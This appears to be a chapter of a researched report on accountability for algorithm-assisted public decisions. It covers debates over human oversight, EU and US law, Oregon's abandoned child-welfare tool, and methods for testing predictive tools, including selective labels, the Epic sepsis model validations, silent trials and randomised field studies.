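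## Who is accountable when a tool advised the decision?

Usually no single person is accountable. Accountability covers four questions: who must give reasons for the decision, whom an employer or court can punish, who can correct the error, and who pays for the harm. The answers can differ, as they did with the software fault in Allegheny County. A screener who dismissed a referral with a mistakenly low score could explain the decision and face discipline for it, but only the county and its developers could fix the software.

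Agencies often answer all four questions by naming the person who made the final decision. Allegheny County, for example, has stressed that its tool does not dictate screening decisions because supervisors have full discretion. Knowing who made the decision does not establish who could have prevented the mistake.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the software makes a particular prediction. Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

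Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that they often can't. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, especially if the worker cannot see how the software produced it.

A ban on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest rule to satisfy, because having an official approve every recommendation may be enough. Giving officials discretion lets them override the software but does not ensure that they judge well. Green cites evidence that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Under rules on "meaningful" oversight, workers are usually expected to understand the software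 and not rely on it too much, but neither explanations nor training reliably achieved this in the research Green reviews.

Green's second objection is that a rule requiring oversight reassures the public even if the oversight catches little, and directs attention to the worker rather than the people in charge when something goes wrong. The Austrian Public Employment Service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. An agency that describes its software in both ways can credit it for good results and blame the caseworker for bad ones. Green thinks this would be a problem even if workers caught errors reliably, because managers and vendors choose the tool and design the system around it.

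Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that staff can oversee it as intended. The agency could use the tool only after public review and approval. If a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, he would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

### What the defenders of discretion can show

The best reply to Green is that workers do correct some errors, and that following the tool every time could be worse. Allegheny's screeners often corrected errors when scores were too low, and Pruss cites a study in which they also reduced the racial gap that the algorithm's recommendations would have produced. In Virginia, judges often did not follow a sentencing tool that would have lengthened sentences for young people.

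Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar evidence on bail. One study compared a widely used risk tool with judges working without it, and found that the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. They also found no sign that judges rely too much on such tools. In Virginia, the recommendations had less influence over time.

This evidence weakens Green's claim about automation bias, but it does not show that oversight works. In the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, so they were not simply approving them all. But their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool, so the trial offers no evidence that having the advice and being free to reject it improved their decisions. Discretion can also help one group and harm another.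 The Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations to close a case, and 100 of them would leave a child in danger. Workers override 60 of those 100, but they also override 90 of the 900 sound recommendations and investigate those families needlessly. A defender of discretion can say that workers caught 60% of the dangerous errors. Green can say that most overrides were wrong and that mistakes rose from 100 to 130. The overrides did more good than harm if leaving a child in danger is three times as bad as a needless investigation (60 × 3 = 180, against 90), but more harm than good if the two are equally bad.

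Defenders therefore need to show what happened after overrides and say how bad they consider each kind of error. Green needs evidence that workers with enough time, records and authority still miss the errors that matter, since much of the research he cites on overrides took place in laboratories. His claim that oversight rules protect managers needs separate evidence, because he supports it with persuasive examples but does not compare agencies with and without such rules.

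### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this shifting of blame a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took much of the blame even though an indicator light had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

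Green sees the same pattern in Detroit. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the way people had used it. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

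But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, a detective who received 25 matches could expect one to be right. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use a poorly tested system known to be less accurate on Black faces.

The officers were punished, and the city paid $300,000 in 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit. It also agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Correcting the underlying problem was up to the people who wrote the department's rules, and it took them more than four years and a lawsuit to agree to this change.

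### Blame for following and blame for overriding

A worker can make a mistake by following a wrong score or by overriding a right one, and is often more likely to be blamed for the override.

Experiments on potential jurors partly support this. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI system and whose patient was then harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if AI software had flagged it than if the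 software had missed it too.

Participants in both studies read short descriptions of medical cases, whereas real jurors hear from experts and argue with one another. A child protection worker is also more likely to face an internal inquiry or newspaper coverage than a jury. But the experiments suggest that a tool can change how much blame a worker gets for the same mistake.

This gives workers a reason to respond to a score even if they learn nothing from it. Let p be the chance that a child is in danger, and suppose that missing the danger would bring B times as much blame as a needless investigation. A worker who wants only to avoid blame will investigate when:

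p × B > (1 − p), or p > 1 / (1 + B)

Suppose the agency considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless investigation, so it wants staff to investigate when the chance of danger is above 10%. The worker's incentives may differ:

| What the screen shows | Blame for missing danger, relative to a needless investigation | The worker investigates above |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 9 times | 10% |
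| High score | 49 times | 2% |
| Low score | 4 times | 20% |

A worker who cares only about avoiding blame investigates high-scoring families the agency would rather leave alone. The same worker closes low-scoring cases the agency would want investigated, because they can cite the score in their defense. The figures are invented and real workers care about much more than blame, but an agency could reduce this distortion by judging decisions on what the worker could have known at the time.

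Workers may also fear that a tool will be used against them. Pruss describes research in which police officers and legal professionals worried that predictive software would let managers monitor their performance. Some delayed using the software or manipulated its data to make it useless. An agency that punishes workers for disagreeing with a score may end up with worse records as well as worse decisions.

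### European law: the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Read literally, this right would not cover a decision made by a person who looked at a risk score first.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants could be unable to get an explanation, because the bank would have to give one without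 knowing how the score was calculated, and the credit agency would have no duty to tell them.

The ruling means that whoever produces a score may have to give reasons for it, even if someone else makes the final decision. How far it applies to frontline work depends on how much workers rely on the score. Child protection teams like those in Douglas County, who seldom change a decision because of the score, probably do not draw on it strongly. A benefits office might be drawing on it strongly if its staff almost always follow the score.

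Under data protection guidance that Green reviews, decisions may count as solely automated if the people making them agree with an algorithm too often. This gives agencies a reason to want workers to disagree with the algorithm sometimes, even when that leads to more mistakes.

### European law: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead classifies tools mainly by purpose. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a caseworker approve each recommendation.

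The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes as high-risk software that listens to emergency calls and helps the call handler recognise life-threatening cases, much like the system in Copenhagen, and tools that recommend to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefits. Software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt from the high-risk rules as long as the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. That exemption relies on the kind of checking Green doubts, since a busy case handler may read only the summary. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name child protection, and it is unclear if another heading would cover a score that helps decide whether to investigate a family.

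The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. *Article 27* requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using most high-risk systems.

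Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards had been published.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency calls and public benefits |
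| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use |

The last date matters most for many frontline workers. A job centre that has a high-risk tool before December 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply, as long as nobody significantly changes the tool's design.

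Article 14 partly answers Green's first objection by requiring that people can oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. An organisation might train its staff about automation bias without knowing whether they notice wrong advice. Article 26 does more to answer his second objection by making the organisation responsible for training, authority and support. An employer that gave a caseworker two minutes to check a complicated score could not then easily blame only the caseworker.

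The Act also lets someone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right formally began to apply in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before then. AlgoSoc argues that the right adds little, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide one, as the GDPR often does.

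Neither right entitles an injured person to compensation. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable if a defect causes death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, even if nobody was negligent. A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software may therefore have a claim against its maker, but a jobseeker who lost a place on a course because of a bad score probably would not.

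### American law: State v. Loomis and the federal rules

In the best-known American case, a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score properly because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It required a written warning about the tool's limitations and required judges to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

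Green considers this reasoning contradictory. If a score can only inform sentences that judges would have imposed anyway, using it is pointless, and if it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences. A judge could reply that a score might prompt a closer look at the evidence, which could then justify a different sentence on its own. But the defendant would still have trouble finding out how much the score mattered. The ruling requires the judge to give reasons, but the company that produced the score can keep its method secret.

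In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The memo treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and then had to stop using any system that fell short unless a senior official granted a waiver. These rules do not bind county child protection departments, state courts or city police, which make most of the decisions described here.

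Sometimes nobody is held liable. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a county had not violated a boy's constitutional rights when its social workers failed to protect him from his father, despite repeated reports of abuse. The beatings left the boy with permanent brain damage. If a screener saw a mistakenly low risk score and left a child in danger, the child would face the same obstacle to a constitutional claim, but may be able to sue under state law.

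### Oregon drops its tool

Oregon's Department of Human Services began using its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. The tool, inspired by one in Allegheny County, gave hotline workers a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care or be the subject of another investigation. In spring 2022, the Associated Press reported on research showing that the Allegheny tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. Weeks later, Oregon's department told staff they would stop using its tool at the end of June. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had raised concerns about racial bias in such tools, welcomed the decision.

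The department's leaders chose the tool and later withdrew it, giving only limited reasons. An email to staff mentioned "extensive analysis" and the aim of reducing disparities in who gets investigated, but a spokesman would not describe the disparities. He said the algorithm was no longer necessary because it did not fit a new screening process, Structured Decision Making. The Associated Press's report on the withdrawal mentions no discipline for officials and no compensation for families.

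In Oregon, blame fell mainly on the algorithm rather than on hotline workers, so the case does not fit the moral crumple zone. This was convenient for the department, which could remove the software without explaining who had approved it or what had gone wrong. A family investigated after a high score between 2018 and 2022 could not tell from the announcement whether the tool had treated them unfairly, and counties considering a similar tool could not tell whether Oregon had found a fault they should look for in theirs.

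## What can be tested before a tool influences any decision?

Before a tool influences any decision, an agency can find out how well the tool predicts, whether it works with the agency's own live data, and how many cases it would flag. The agency can test the tool on old records, at another site or in a later period, in a simulation of the work, and in a silent trial. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases, but its output is hidden from the people making the decisions. Each test can catch faults the others miss, but none can show what workers will do once they see the output.

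### Old records

Developers can first test the model on past records that they set aside when fitting it, as Douglas County's developers did. This test shows whether the patterns in the model hold beyond the cases used to fit it.

A model can perform too well on held-out referrals because the same children are often reported more than once. If one of a child's referrals is used to fit the model and another to test it, the result will partly reflect how well the model fits families already in its data. Developers can avoid this by keeping all of a family's records in either the training set or the test set.

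The records used to fit and test a tool also usually come from the same offices and years. Douglas County's records were from 2015 and 2016, so the test could not reveal anything that had changed by 2019, when the county started using the tool.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Old records often contain outcomes only for the cases someone chose to act on. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant, and a hospital has a test result only if a doctor ordered the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

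Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports, each about one child, and investigates 300. A tool would have flagged 200 of the 1,000. Assume that an investigation always reveals whether the child is in danger.

| | Investigated, in danger | Investigated, not in danger | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 162 | 620 |
| Total | 78 | 222 | 700 |

Among the investigated children, the tool made 78 errors (60 false alarms and 18 misses), an error rate of 26%. Its error rate among the other 700 is unknown. It could have made no errors, if all 80 flagged children were in danger and none of the other 620 were, or it could have been wrong about all 700.

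| Measure | Investigated children only | Lowest possible for all 1,000 | Highest possible for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 26% | 8% | 78% |
| Children in danger whom the tool missed | 23% | 11% | 91% |
| Flagged children who were not in danger | 50% | 30% | 70% |

If a share s of cases have known outcomes and the error rate among them is e, the overall error rate lies between s × e and s × e + (1 − s). Narrowing this range requires a larger share of known outcomes or an extra assumption; more records of the same kind will not help.

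### Assumptions that narrow the range

The most convenient assumption is that, among flagged and unflagged children alike, those who weren't investigated are in danger as often as those who were. Statisticians call this "missing at random". In the example, 40 of the 80 flagged children who weren't investigated would then be in danger, as would 62 of the 620 unflagged ones. The tool's overall error rate would be 18%, but it would miss 44% of all children in danger, nearly twice its miss rate among investigated children.

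The assumption is doubtful here because screeners choose whom to investigate partly on what the caller tells them, which the tool does not use. It also doesn't help an evaluator if staff never investigate a certain kind of report. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, suggest training a model on staff decisions when many staff would evidently decide the same way, and on recorded outcomes otherwise. Using data from a child maltreatment hotline, they found high-risk cases that staff recognised but that a model trained to predict foster placement partly missed. Their method assumes that experts are right when they agree, but they acknowledge that experts can share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, which the records alone cannot rule out.

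A more cautious evaluator can make a weaker assumption and report a range instead of a single estimate. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for calculating these ranges, called bounds, when unrecorded facts may have affected both the decision and the outcome. For example, an evaluator might assume only that uninvestigated children are no more likely to be in danger than investigated children with the same flag. The error rate would then be between 12% and 22%, and the tool would miss between 15% and 57% of the children in danger. Even this assumption fails if screeners often dismiss the wrong reports.

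Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers can also narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose the screener in the example has a colleague who received 1,000 similar reports, investigated 600 and found 120 children in danger. Between 120 and 520 of the colleague's 1,000 children were in danger, depending on how many of the 400 uninvestigated children were. If reports were assigned to screeners at random, roughly the same range must apply to the first screener's 1,000. The first screener found 78 children in danger, so between about 42 and 442 of the 700 uninvestigated children were also in danger. This lowers the tool's highest possible error rate from 78% to 60%.

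Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges in a similar way. The comparison works only if the decision-makers receive similar cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that hotline staff on night or weekend shifts may get very different calls.

The most direct remedy is to test the tool against an outcome that is recorded whatever the agency decides. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not a caseworker visited the family, so the Douglas County developers and the Larimer County researchers both used medical or serious-incident data. But these records leave out neglect that never leads to treatment. An investigation may also prevent the injury that the tool predicted, making a correct prediction look wrong. Evaluators therefore have to assume that visits have little effect on the outcome, or estimate that effect separately.

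### Comparing two tools when outcomes are missing

An agency may be able to tell which of two tools is better without knowing how accurate either is. Suppose the first tool makes 78 errors among the 300 investigated children, the second makes 60, and the two disagree about only ten of the other 700. The second tool then makes between 8 and 28 fewer errors overall, whatever happened to those ten children.

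*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to fairness. It studies the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of best available compromises among accuracy for one group, accuracy for another, and equal treatment of the two. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule using the same information does at least as well on all three and better on at least one.

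They show how to test whether any pattern of missing outcomes would put an existing yes-or-no rule on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. For this result, they measure accuracy by counting errors and fairness by comparing the share of each group that the rule selects. Under the stronger assumption that outcomes are missing at random, they can estimate the frontier itself, and can do so for other measures too.

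This could help a regulator decide whether an agency should have used a less discriminatory tool. However, the October 2026 draft is theoretical, and its software and applications to real data are still in development. Selecting equal shares of two groups is also a questionable standard if one group faces more danger than the other.

### The Epic sepsis model outside its developer's tests

An external validation tests a finished model on people from another place or a later time. The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations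 at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63.

In this test, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors needed help to notice even fewer of the flagged patients. About one in 38, or 183 patients, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and what his team found. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a stricter definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to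 hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

It matters when a score is recorded, because the original sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics can look accurate without telling the doctor anything new. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

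Later tests at other hospitals mostly agreed with Michigan's, but their results varied a lot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the sepsis model covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between results was due to chance, so the average doesn't reliably show how well the model will work at any one hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

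Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the meta-analysis had mostly covered first-generation models, and cited this study as independent validation of the current one.

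The new version is clearly better, but hospitals still cannot rely on another hospital's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Even with thresholds set for each hospital, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

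Wong and colleagues tested the new version while clinicians were already seeing its alerts. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make its own prediction look correct. Recorded sepsis did not rise after the switch, which makes a large distortion unlikely. The count would still miss patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, which is another case of selective labels. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

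### Simulating the work around the tool

An accurate tool can fail if nobody has time to act on its output. A simulation can reveal this by sending imaginary patients or clients through a computer model of the service.

Suppose one threshold produces 60 alerts a day, nine of them for patients with sepsis, and a higher one produces 25, six of them for patients with sepsis. If nurses can check only 25 alerts a day and choose them more or less at random, they will reach about four patients with sepsis at the lower threshold and all six at the higher one, even though the lower threshold flags more cases.

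A fuller simulation also has to specify how often patients arrive, how long each task takes, how many beds are free and how often staff follow the advice. The last is especially hard to guess. Penda's clinical officers, for example, fully followed only about one red alert in five. Running the simulation with several rates of compliance at least shows whether the case for the tool depends on that guess.

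Such work is rare. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) found at least 886 studies of medical decision aids from three decades, fewer than 3% of which simulated the wider process of care. Those that did usually measured patient outcomes, efficiency or cost, and neglected staff well-being. People relying on a simulation that leaves out fatigue could choose a threshold that works for a week but exhausts the nurses within a month.

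### A silent trial, step by step

A silent trial uses real patients instead of imaginary ones. The team first decides which version of the tool to test, what counts as a correct prediction and how good the results must be. Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic model this way at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits and did not change it during the trial, which ran from March to August 2024.

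The team then connects the tool to live records. At Mass General Brigham, the software calculated a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored it without showing it to clinicians. This tests the tool's predictions and, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, also shows whether the necessary data arrive reliably, whether the calculation is fast enough and whether there would be too many alerts. Tests on old records can miss such problems because those records include laboratory results that arrived hours after the tool would have needed them.

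Clinicians treat patients as usual, and researchers later find out what happened to each one. Dutta and colleagues extracted these outcomes from the records of 198,494 visits and reviewed 35 patients' records to check the method. They then compared the outcomes with each patient's highest score before sepsis began. The table uses the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each definition of sepsis.

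| Definition of sepsis | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1, used to report on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used in public health | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model did best by one measure under SEP-1 and by another under Sepsis-3, so a hospital should choose its definition before it sees the results. The AUROCs were also high partly because many visits were easy to classify. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

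Finally, the team decides whether to reject the tool, repair it or move to a trial in which staff see its output. A repaired tool needs another silent trial with new patients, because a team that keeps adjusting a model to the same cases will eventually fit it to patterns that don't hold for other patients.

### A model that flagged every kidney

Silent trials can catch faults that would be dangerous in use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that examined ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which would need surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on images set aside from the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions while the clinical team treated patients without seeing those predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

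The researchers first suspected that the cause was the new patients, who were younger than those in the original data and differed in which kidney was obstructed. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new ones raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC reached about 0.91.

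Kwong and colleagues also found that a prediction took less than a minute, and they surveyed families about the use of AI in their care. They reported sensitivity above 90% for both sexes, but the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. The model detected all six, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity in girls could still be little more than 50%.

The trial also counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If a surgeon operated needlessly and the model had correctly predicted no obstruction, the trial would count that prediction as an error. Hiding a tool's output keeps it from affecting the outcomes, but doesn't make those outcomes a better measure of what matters. In a silent trial in child protection, the agency would still not know what happened to many of the children it did not investigate.

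### What silent trials usually leave out

Few silent trials are as thorough as these. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. These 75 varied in their names for silent trials, their reasons for running them and the results they reported. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians at the site established about the patient, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The articles also contained relatively little about how people would use the tool or about the views of patients and staff.

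Part of the reason is that silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the review's publication. An international project called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is writing some. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce the project and argue that silent trials should also cover fairness to local groups, the choice of thresholds, the fit with existing work and the involvement of patients. Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt a tool.

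Staff can help test the tool without seeing live output, for example by trying the screen on old cases and saying which alerts they would have ignored. But they may respond differently on a busy shift, when patients depend on their answers.

### From good predictions to better decisions

Even an excellent silent trial does not show how a tool will affect decisions. In Copenhagen, software recognised more cardiac arrests than call handlers did, but showing the handlers its warnings produced no clear improvement. Few developers test for such effects. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

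A silent trial can estimate a tool's maximum benefit if the team also records what staff notice for themselves. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis during the trial. Staff recognise 75 of them, and the hidden tool flags 60, including 15 whom staff miss. The tool could therefore raise the number recognised to 90 at most, provided that staff act on every correct alert and stay as watchful as before.

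If staff ignore the alerts, the total stays at 75. If they act on only five of the 15 useful alerts, and the lack of an alert leads them to overlook ten patients they would once have noticed, the total falls to 70. The same silent results are compatible with all three outcomes. To find out which would occur, the hospital has to show the alerts to some staff and compare their patients with those of staff who don't see them, preferably choosing the groups at random.

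## Which field studies can show that a tool improves decisions?

A field study can show that a tool improves decisions if it compares similar cases handled by workers with and without the tool, and follows what happens to the people in those cases. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the cases similar. The results with the tool have to include cases where workers ignored its advice or trusted it too much, because workers will also do this in an agency that adopts the tool.

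An agency that also wants to know whether the tool would do better alone can add a third group in which the tool makes the decisions. This is an option if the law allows it and mistakes would do little harm, for example when choosing which jobseekers get a reminder letter. Otherwise, evaluators can record what the tool would have decided in each case and estimate the results, though often only as a range.

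### Choosing what to randomise

Evaluators can assign the tool to cases, people, workers, teams, sites or dates. The choice affects how many cases they need and how much they risk contamination, which occurs when the tool influences cases or workers meant to be without it.

| Unit | Main route of contamination | Cost in sample size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | The same worker handles both kinds of case | None | Emergency calls in Copenhagen |
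| Person or household | The same worker handles both kinds of case, but repeat reports stay in one group | Small | Families in Larimer County |
| Worker | Colleagues talk and share clients | Moderate | Clinical officers in Nairobi |
| Team | Staff move between teams | Moderate to large | Douglas County, by team and day |
| Site | Staff or clients move between sites | Large | X-ray reading in Brazilian cities |
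| Date | Workers remember what they learned, and clients return on other days | Depends on the number of days | Colonoscopy software in Poland |

Randomising by case reduces the number of cases a trial needs because evaluators can compare cases handled by the same person on the same day. But workers may apply what the tool has taught them to the cases without it, which leads the trial to underestimate the tool's benefit. Suppose a tool cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but a fifth of the comparison cases benefit just as much from what workers have learned. The comparison group's failure rate drops to 1.8%, and the trial measures a fall of 0.8 percentage points instead of 1. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 56% more cases (1 / 0.8²), and even a very large trial would underestimate the benefit.

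Workers may also treat a tool differently when they see it only some of the time. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, suggest that a judge who gets a score in half of all cases may ignore it to stay consistent, but would use it if it were always available. A trial would then underestimate the tool's effect. A trial can also overestimate the benefit when workers have limited time. Suppose a team can make ten extra visits a week. If the tool covers half the cases and flags ten families, the team can visit them all. With full coverage it flags twenty, and the team can still visit only ten, so the trial would have overestimated the benefit per flagged family.

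Raji and Liu derive these effects from models of behaviour, so they identify problems that could occur in a trial rather than ones observed in practice. They point to a two-level design as a remedy. Evaluators could randomly assign some judges to see scores in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters, then randomly choose which of each judge's cases come with scores. If judges respond differently at the two levels, a trial at one level is a poor guide to what would happen if judges saw scores in every case.

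Randomising by worker prevents the most direct form of contamination but not others. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues had to exclude 306 patients who saw officers from both groups. A configuration error also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, and officers in the same clinic could discuss cases.

Randomising individual workers makes little sense when a group uses a tool together, such as a score shown to a child protection team. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* recommends randomising whole groups, such as clinics or hospitals, for such tools. Researchers can also switch a tool on and off by date and compare each team with itself, but *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn with the tool may carry over into the periods without it.

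### The cost of randomising by clinician

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so 100 patients of one clinician provide less information than 100 patients of 100 clinicians. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity. A value of 0.01 means that differences between clinicians account for 1% of the variation in outcomes. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the sample a trial needs:

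design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

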